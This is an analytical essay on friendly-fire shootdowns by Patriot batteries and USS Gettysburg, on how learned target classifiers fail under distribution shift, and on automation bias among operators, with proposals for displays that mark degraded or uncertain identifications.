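The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by hand-written rules, and shows the results to its crew as icons. One icon stands for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw that icon coming straight at them, but the object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base. The Patriot crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

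The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles used flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rules were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and were following up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

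The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The category was therefore provisional, but nothing in the Ministry of Defence summary suggests that the icon showed this or distinguished close matches from loose ones. The inquiry wanted narrower rules, which would have kept this aircraft out of the category but would not have shown a crew which of the remaining matches were doubtful.

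The missing IFF reply was weaker supporting evidence than it seemed. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the inquiry found that the cockpit might not display certain power failures. The navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but aircrews could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

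The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably successfully. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure like this one could be expected to occur.

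US Patriot units made eleven engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties flown, but 18% of the engagements, because real targets were so scarce. The nine successes were all against ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target a US crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the icon was wrong the one time a US crew fired on it in that war. FlightGlobal reports that the same battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. That may have strengthened the crew's trust in the anti-radiation missile icon, although the earlier success had not tested it.

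### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so Patriot units set their launchers to standby. This let the software stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of both incidents, describes how this arrangement led to the second shootdown.

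Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. It launched a newer type of Patriot missile, which switches on its own seeker near its target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

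The accounts differ on what went wrong in the software. The Defense Science Board and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describe an aircraft that the system classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley's later account describes a false track and an aircraft that happened to be nearby. The difference matters to a designer because better classification rules might correct a wrong label on a real aircraft, but a false track needs a second sensor to show that nothing is there.

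The word "ready" misled the director because the same command prepared a launcher in one mode and fired it in another. The mode was set at the batteries, and Hawley writes that the director either did not know it or forgot it under pressure. A console that showed "automatic: will fire when ready" would have covered both possibilities.

### No reply, or no working equipment

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

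The Navy released its 152-page investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its list of intermittent IFF faults, in which the equipment showed "stale IFF video", failed to display replies in Mode 5 (the successor to Mode 4), and did not match replies to the tracks on the network through which ships share radar data. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had been degraded for weeks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it went down for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. The investigators still listed a fault in the position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

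The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information centre had just changed, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Some of the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

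That belief changes what a missing reply is worth. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft for every missile among the contacts, that missiles never reply, and that working equipment shows a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Condition of the ship's IFF | Friendly aircraft that show no reply | Chance that a contact with no reply is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 83% |
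| Losing half of all replies | 51% | 16% |
| Down | 100% | 9% |

The 9% in the bottom row is the share of missiles among all contacts, so the missing reply adds no information there. An operator who believes the equipment works will reason from the top row, but the contact can look the same on the screen in all three rows.

It isn't publicly known whether any console displayed a warning about the IFF, so the claim that the consoles did not show the failure is partly an inference from what the operators did not know. It is also unclear how the jets' classification changed from "unknown" to "anti-ship missile", which is the step a designer could learn most from. At least one other display was correct. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer saw blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, where the ship had reported a missile. By then the shooting had begun. Someone called "Stop shooting at us"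 over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times.

### Whether training and command explain more than screens

Most of the official findings emphasised factors other than the display. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and aircraft routing. It did not list displays, but it did list the classification criteria, which determined the icon. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

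Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

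The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg incident to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It doesn't mention IFF. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the full investigation found the commanding officer most at fault and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

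One comparison favours the Navy's emphasis. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF software fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If the fault were enough by itself to cause a shootdown, more American jets would probably have been shot down. But few of those ships can have had a new watch, a returning strike and a recent attack within the same hour, so the comparison shows that the fault had to combine with other conditions, not that it was harmless.

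The Defense Science Board listed Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" as one of three shortfalls, along with the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF and weak information sharing between air-defence systems. It said Patriot was largely automatic and built for heavy missile attacks, which made it poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with combined changes to software, displays and training.

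Hawley's 2007 report gives neither side clear support. He warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do, and traces the shootings to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include what the tests had found. His two main recommendations were to rethink the automation and the operators' role in it and to develop more expert crews, not to change the symbols on the screen.

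The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight to its firing decisions. Even so, Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He takes this as evidence that the Army still trains its crews too briefly and moves them on too soon. It could also be evidence that training cannot compensate for the design, and the tests he mentions cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

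Interface design mattered more in some of these cases than in others. A more tentative icon might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had a minute to act, permission to fire and a doctrine of firing early. The 2003 F/A-18 case is the strongest evidence that interface design matters, since the director did not want to shoot but gave an order that led to a missile launch. The Tor-M1 crew skipped a procedure, but the machine was also badly designed, because one skipped step could rotate its entire picture without a warning.

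Training can teach a crew that IFF sometimes fails, but the Gettysburg's crew couldn't have learned from training that it had failed that night. They could have learned it from a good handover between watches. The console could also have shown it, without depending on a tired sailor to remember to mention it.

The standard investigators used to judge the captain is also somewhat suspect. They found his decision wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. Investigators assemble that totality afterwards from many consoles, logs and interviews, and much of what a ship's crew collectively knows never reaches the captain. The Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in 2003 because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley called obvious hindsight bias. The Gettysburg's investigators did recognise the difficulty, writing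 that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him and that his team was unable to help him regain awareness of the situation.

The Navy has acted on both explanations. It says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis, and it has started 15 training initiatives.

### What the screen should mark

A display should mark a degraded input at the point where someone relies on it. When a contact gives no IFF reply, the console could show beside it whether the aircraft failed to answer, the operator never sent the query, the codes were not loaded, or the equipment was suspect. A ship can test its equipment continually against aircraft whose identity it already knows, such as its own helicopter. The classification software must also receive this information. Patriot's rules counted a missing reply towards classifying a contact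 as a hostile missile, and they should stop doing so when the battery can't query aircraft properly. A mobile radar's display could similarly show that the vehicle has moved since its last alignment.

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command applied this principle to the cockpit. He recommended a warning for every way the aircraft's IFF could fail, and a query and reply with a controller after every take-off.

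The Gettysburg's IFF failed so often that a general warning light might have been on for much of the deployment, and the crew would soon have stopped noticing it. They would be more likely to notice a mark on the affected contact that becomes prominent only when someone prepares to fire at that contact.

When sources disagree, the display should show the disagreement. Software that merges conflicting reports into one symbol has to choose one of them, which hides the conflict from the person who decides. A contact that one ship holds as a missile and another as a friendly jet could carry both labels until someone resolves them. This requires a second source, and the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because the links and the ability to match tracks between systems were missing. A lone battery's screen could at least mark each track that rests on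 a single sensor. The phantom missile of 2003 would have carried this mark, but so would every track on a battery with no data link, and crews there would learn little from it.

The display should also keep the label "unknown" until the object is identified. A track that loosely fits the rules for an anti-radiation missile could appear as an unknown object with a possible match, along with the criteria it meets and those it doesn't. If an operator or the software later changes the label, the screen could keep the old one and show the reason for the change. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew would have seen that the object labeled a missile was a descending track with no IFF reply on the one mode they could use.

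Labeling a contact "unknown" does not by itself prevent a mistaken shot. The Gettysburg's crew had classified the jets as "unknown" and fired anyway, and a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile may have less than a minute before impact. Rules of engagement therefore have to state what a crew may do about an approaching unknown contact. A screen that keeps showing that the identification is uncertain will also sometimes delay a shot that should have been fired.

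## How learned classifiers fail differently from fixed sensors

Inquiries into the earlier shootdowns could point to equipment faults, such as Patriot's overly broad rule or the misaligned radar that Iran blamed for the loss of flight 752. A learned classifier can label a bus as a rocket launcher even when the camera and software work as intended and diagnostics detect no fault. The label is wrong because the bus, or the street behind it, differs from the pictures the classifier learned from.

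### Limits that engineers can specify

The output of a fixed sensor, such as a radar or an IFF interrogator, follows from known physics and hand-written rules, so engineers can calculate many of the sensor's limits before anyone uses it. For example, a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft with half the reflecting area of another should first appear at about 84% of the distance at which the other does.

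Engineers can also choose how many false alarms to accept from noise (random fluctuations in the receiver) and clutter (echoes from waves, rain or buildings). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, describes early detectors that hold the false-alarm rate constant. For each cell in the image, such a detector averages the power in *N* neighbouring cells, multiplies the average by a factor *α* to set a threshold, and flags the cell if its power exceeds that threshold. In even clutter whose power follows an exponential distribution, the probability of a false alarm is (1 + *α*/*N*)^(−*N*), so the engineer can pick a rate and solve for *α*. With 16 neighbours and an *α* of about 12.5, one empty cell in 10,000 raises a false alarm. This rate is the same in calm and rough seas because the threshold rises with the clutter.

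The formula fails at a coastline, where a cell of rough ground may be next to cells of quiet water, but an engineer can foresee this from the formula's assumptions and describe it in the manual. A radar can also test itself by feeding a signal of known strength into its own receiver and checking the output. This test detects dead amplifiers and drifting components, but not a wrong setting for the direction the vehicle faces.

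Fixed sensors can detect an object but are poor at telling one type of truck from another, which is one reason the field moved towards learned classifiers. Training adjusts a classifier's millions of numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on the example images. Nobody specifies which image features the weights respond to, so the classifier's limits can't be derived from a formula.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with machine learning, which works on probabilities and can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate. Most trained image classifiers also give the same output for the same image, so the first part of this contrast is slightly off. Classifiers are hard to predict because they can give different labels to two images that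 look alike to a person, and nobody can find the reason by inspecting the weights.

### Changes in appearance and changes in base rate

Let *x* be the image of an object and *y* its true type. The training set is a sample from a joint distribution *p*_train(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination of image and type. Objects in the field follow another distribution, *p*_field(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that the two differ. Either distribution can be split into two factors:

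*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

The first factor is the base rate, and the second describes how objects of each type look to the sensor. Any shift therefore changes the base rate, the appearance, or both.

At a fixed threshold, the share of hostile objects the classifier catches and the share of harmless objects it wrongly flags depend only on how the objects look. If only the base rate changes, both shares stay as they were in testing, and someone who knows the new base rate can calculate what fraction of flags to expect to be correct. If the objects' appearance changes, the old test results no longer apply, and new ones require labelled images from the new conditions. The table extends the earlier illustration of 1,000 objects to changes in appearance.

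| What has changed since training | Hostile | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags (about) | Share of flags that are right | Hostile objects missed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 95% | 5% | 68 | 28% | 1 |
| Base rate: fewer targets | 2 | 95% | 5% | 52 | 4% | 0 |
| Appearance: harmless objects resemble targets | 20 | 95% | 15% | 166 | 11% | 1 |
| Appearance: targets no longer resemble the training images | 20 | 30% | 5% | 55 | 11% | 14 |

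An analyst might notice the jump to 166 flags but cannot tell an area with hardly any targets from one where the classifier misses most of them, because both produce a little over 50 flags.

Base rate and appearance usually change together. A town has fewer hostile vehicles than an armoured column in open desert, and it also has buses, skips and market stalls that the training images may have lacked. The earlier calculation for a town with two hostile vehicles kept the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the actual rate would probably be higher.

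### The 2021 test and the 2024 Maven figures

The most quoted military example comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One reported his remarks in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from one sensor at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

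*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the 25% as a score in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson's figures were also approximate, and he didn't say how many images were used. The gap between the program's 90% confidence and its 25% accuracy is a failure of calibration. This matters more to an operator than the low accuracy itself, because the program's confidence gave no sign that its accuracy had fallen.

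The Maven figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes that report, gives a correct identification rate of about 60% for Maven in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Livingstone adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the analysts' rate in those conditions or either side's number of false alarms, so the 24-point gap is only a rough comparison. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also objected that software can search far more ground than an analyst.

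The same software can look accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. A week after Maven's first combat trials in December 2017, it could identify people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. These figures could both be true if vehicles were rare in the footage. During one raid, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

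Manson describes how the algorithms later performed worse when objects and backgrounds looked different. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert scored 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, and their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

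### Radar images with the vehicle removed

A classifier may learn something other than the object. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. Researchers have compared methods for over 25 years on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and the methods now score about 99%.

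Shaya blanked out the centre of every image in the MSTAR radar dataset, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a modern network on the frames. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground differed between vehicles' images in some way that the network could use to classify them without seeing the vehicle. Researchers had warned about this problem in MSTAR since 2004.

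*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark of the same name, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya found the same shortcut there. Accuracy was 63% with the vehicles blanked out, compared with 91% on whole images and 2.5% for random guessing. Shaya then trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the city, factory and woodland scenes.

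| What the network sees | Correct on held-out images from the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and a narrow margin | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so what the network had learned about backgrounds was lowering its accuracy there. But a network that saw only the vehicle still lost 64 points, so the background explains only a small part of the drop. Eight points may be an underestimate, because the margin around the vehicle still contains some ground. *ATRNet-STAR* attributes much of the difficulty to buildings and trees, which hide the vehicles or mix their echoes with the vehicles'.

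Not every change does this much damage. The original benchmark compared ten methods and changed one condition at a time.

| Condition that differs from training | Accuracy of the ten methods |
|---|---|
| None | 76–96% |
| Radar band | 61–89% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 49–85% |
| Height of the viewing angle | 22–43% |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 15–29% |
| Scene | 13–34% |

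The matched test had two to four times as much training data as the others, which may explain part of the gap. The extra data cannot explain most of the gap, because the best method reached 89% on a new radar band with only 28,000 training images, against 68,000 for the matched test. The matched score may also be too high, because the test's designers split the images at random. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so the test could include near-copies of training images.

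A learned classifier can identify most vehicle types fairly well but fail on those with less varied training images. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types at both a low and a steep viewing angle, and on ten more types only at the low one. At the steep angle, the network identified the ten correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it was trained without steep-angle images of any type. It mislabeled nearly 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those 30. An operator would meanwhile have seen it identify the 30 types correctly 69% of the time. Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the results are based on the labels the network chose rather than on confidence scores, and it had no "unknown" category.

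Wrong labels in the training images are harder to discover because the test images can carry the same errors. Manson says the military volunteers who first labelled Maven's images were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures. If the same people label the test images and make the same mistakes, the test will mark the classifier correct when it repeats them.

### Infrared images and poor light

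In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) examined nine public datasets of infrared drone images and trained detectors on three of them. Their best detector still missed over 40% of the drones. It did worst with very small drones, cluttered city backgrounds and thermal crossover, when a drone is about as warm as whatever is behind it. In a crossover, the sensor records little contrast, so retraining may not help much. But the choice of training images mattered more than the model's size or generation. Some datasets had label boxes that barely overlapped a drone, and others had timestamps or crosshairs burned into the picture, which a detector could learn as a cue.

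Synthetic images can help detectors work in settings they were not trained on. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained vehicle detectors on three infrared datasets and tested them on two others. The detectors' mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when they miss objects or draw false boxes, was 50.8 on the more familiar dataset and 25.6 on the less familiar one. The team then turned colour photographs from the new settings into artificial infrared images and added these to the training set, which raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. Training on real infrared images from those settings still worked better. The method needs colour photographs of the new area, which a force may lack at the start of a war.

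A model trained without real infrared labels still performs poorly on infrared images. *Thermal-Det* (2026) reached an average precision of 0.096 out of 1 on a difficult infrared benchmark, compared with 0.081 for an earlier model.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three kinds of detector that search for missing people in drone images from ordinary cameras. With the images darkened to about a twentieth of their original light, equivalent to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either of two datasets. On 300 real night images, they found 2 of 759 people. Heavy rain reduced detections by at most 11% on one dataset, so the failure was specific to the dark. A military drone would normally use an infrared camera at night, which makes this exact failure less likely. But whenever a detector misses everyone in a frame, for whatever reason, the operator sees the same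 result as when nobody is there.

Under changed conditions, the 2025 and 2026 results are better than guessing but still too poor to rely on without human checking. They measure different tasks from the 2021 test, so they can't be compared with that 25% to calculate a rate of improvement. The gains are clearest when developers can obtain real or artificial images of the new conditions. All these studies used fairly small specialised networks, and none tested the largest general-purpose AI models as detectors. The military's own classifiers may perform better or worse than the public ones. Reports on military systems are also mixed. After an effort begun in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, Maven's developers showed that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's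 only camera could disrupt tracking. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson adds that automatic target recognition aboard the drones had not succeeded.

### One error on hundreds of objects

A classifier applies the same weights to every image. If it mistakes one water tanker for a launcher, it will probably do the same for every similar tanker in similar light, on every system that runs the same version. Tired analysts also make mistakes, but these are likely to differ from one analyst to another.

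Suppose a classifier labels a list of 200 objects with an average error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, about ten labels will be wrong, and the number will usually fall between 4 and 16. If the objects are so alike that the classifier gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of 200. Average accuracy is 95% in both cases. Between these extremes, the variance of the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the number of objects, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between the errors on any two objects. A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation from 3 errors to 31. A commander who has seen the system work well on many lists may therefore still receive one with far more errors.

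Agreement from a second classifier may add little assurance, because models with similar training data can share their mistakes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors had quite different designs, but all failed in the dark. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the background slightly more than the first network did. Errors can also spread through later stages, which the ICRC calls cascading errors. If the software that ranks targets and proposes weapons takes a wrong label as its input, several screens will show consistent information based on the same error.

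Software updates cause a related problem. A new version that raises accuracy from 90% to 94% on 1,000 objects might correct 80 old errors and introduce 40 new ones. An analyst who had learned to distrust the old version's labels on fuel trucks would now be checking the wrong vehicles and trusting labels that had become unreliable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on darkened images and recovered between 6 and 19 percentage points in the dark. The retrained detectors did worse in some other conditions, by amounts that varied with the design, and the improvement did not carry over to real night images. Manson describes the Maven team calling companies for better algorithms and retraining them overnight during the first weeks in Ukraine. During those weeks, an analyst could have come back from a rest period to a system with different weaknesses.

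### Deception

Enemies try to make classifiers fail. Camouflage and decoys also work against people and fixed sensors, but a learned classifier gives an enemy another way to cause errors, because it may depend on features that no person would look at. The ICRC warns that an opponent can cause errors that operators cannot detect, and can make the training data out of date by changing its behaviour. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Matviyuk has a commercial interest and was speaking loosely, but a test on vehicles parked in the open would not have predicted such a low rate.

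Deception also undermines the usual error estimates. A test with random images measures how often the classifier fails by chance, but an opponent who finds one reliable failure can repeat it whenever it is useful.

### Whether fixed sensors fail in the same way

This contrast is arguably unfair to learned classifiers, because fixed sensors also fail when circumstances change. Engineers who had studied missiles wrote Patriot's rules, and those rules failed on a descending Tornado for much the same reason that a learned classifier might. The Vincennes received a misleading IFF reply partly because a layer of air was carrying radio signals unusually far. Fixed sensors can also share a fault, as the Navy's ships did with IFF. Developers can retrain a classifier within days and run it on a million stored images overnight, while a new radar takes years.

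Much of this is right, and it defeats any claim that fixed sensors are safe and learned ones are not. But the boundary of a fixed sensor's failure is easier to find. The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria and see that the Tornado met them. Shaya had to train networks on altered images to learn that the background mattered, and even then could not say which features of the ground the networks had used. Patriot's history also shows that people do not always fix the faults they are able to find.

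Retraining does work. Maven's detection scores in Ukraine began to recover after the team obtained satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. But the team couldn't get those images until the tanks were there, and Manson points out that the delay matters most in the opening days of a war. Simulation could shorten it. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) presents a simulator that produces 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. The obstacle is now the realism of the images rather than their number, since classifiers trained on simulated radar images tend to do poorly on real ones.

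Testing at scale is an advantage if the tests cover the right conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran 168 combinations of detector, dataset and image condition on a single consumer graphics card. No radar test range could run that many tests for the same price. But adding another million desert images would only make the estimate of performance in the desert more precise.

### What each failure requires of a display

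A designer who knows how a system fails can decide what its operator needs to see.

| Failure | What the display should show |
|---|---|
| Noise, clutter or limited range | The area the sensor can cover at present, with the rest marked as unsearched |
| Misalignment | A check against an object whose position is known |
| A badly written rule | The criteria that the object met and those it did not |
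| Changed appearance | The conditions in which this version was tested, and a warning when the present image falls outside them |
| Changed base rate | How many recent flags in this area turned out to be right |
| Reliance on the background | Test results with the background hidden, and the image without its box so that an analyst can judge it first |
| Rare or missing classes | The list of types the classifier can name, and an "unlike anything in training" result |
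| Wrong labels | A quick way for analysts to record a correction, with the reason |
| Deception | Evidence from a different kind of sensor, kept separate from the classifier's label |
| Errors shared by many objects | Other flags that resemble one an analyst has just rejected |
| A software update | The version number, and examples of objects whose labels have changed |

The software could give some of these warnings without a better classifier. It usually has the elevation angle from which an image was taken. Shaya proposes that it compare this angle with those in the training images of each vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large. In Shaya's tests, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees of difference. The software could make the same comparison for the sensor, the season and the region.

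Such rules catch only the differences that someone thought to record, and simple image measurements can be misleading. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added artificial smoke to one set of images and artificial dust to another, reducing contrast by almost the same amount. One detector found 39% of the people through the smoke but only 6% through the dust, a difference that a warning based on contrast would have missed.

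A crew can also test the classifier on the spot. Before searching a valley at dusk, the crew could fly the drone over ten of its own parked trucks and count how many the classifier marks. If it marks only two, an empty screen over the valley is weak evidence that no trucks are there. Marking all ten would be less informative, because the enemy's trucks may be of another type and under camouflage nets.

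## When operators follow the machine and when they overrule it

An analyst who sees a box around a truck can accept the label or reject it, and the label can be right or wrong.

| Advice | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct use | Error, possibly from algorithm aversion |
| Wrong | Error, possibly from automation bias | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice doesn't prove that an operator is biased. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, when available evidence shows the machine is wrong. An analyst who accepts a wrong label with no means of checking it isn't biased. Algorithm aversion means rejecting right advice despite good reason to trust it. An analyst who rejects a correct label from a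 program that nobody has tested is being careful.

Automation bias produces two types of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a box that marks a bus as a target. In an error of omission, the operator misses something visible because the machine gave no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with prescribing software. Participants acted on clinically incorrect alerts and overlooked prescribing errors that the software hadn't flagged. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors, however, so switching the software off would have led to more of them overall.

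*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A designer can address the weak form by putting the evidence next to the label, but that won't help an operator who has already seen and discounted it. The weak form resembles complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than the job requires, but automation bias concerns what the operator then does.

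### Justified trust also produces errors

Heavy reliance on a machine that deserves it can look exactly like automation bias on the day the machine is wrong. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, shows why. An operator should call an object hostile when the evidence is at least *β* times likelier to come from a hostile object than from a harmless one. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the best value for someone working alone as

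*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(*V*_correct rejection − *V*_false alarm) / (*V*_hit − *V*_miss)]

where *p* is the probability that the object is hostile and each *V* is the value of that outcome. A classifier's answer changes *p*, so it should change *β* too.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and the classifier catches 95% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an analyst without the classifier should call an object hostile only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to appear if the object is hostile as if it is not. With the classifier, the threshold falls to 2.6 times for a flagged object and rises to 931 times for an unflagged one, assuming the analyst's evidence is independent of the classifier's. An analyst who applies these thresholds perfectly will still sometimes accept a wrong flag and will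 seldom identify a hostile object that the classifier missed.

People sometimes rely too little on a good machine. In Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments, participants who were poor at the task gave less weight than they should have to a classification system that was much better at it than they were.

### Why rare errors get through

Operators tend to catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but still did worse than people doing the job by hand. In a 2016 review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

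One reason is that checks of a more accurate system find fewer errors. Suppose a proper check of a label takes 30 seconds. If one label in ten is wrong, an analyst finds an error every five minutes on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, finding an error takes more than eight hours, and an analyst with other work will reasonably do that instead. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the prescribing experiment, however, neither interruptions nor harder tasks increased automation bias, so workload may affect how often people check more than how they respond to an alert.

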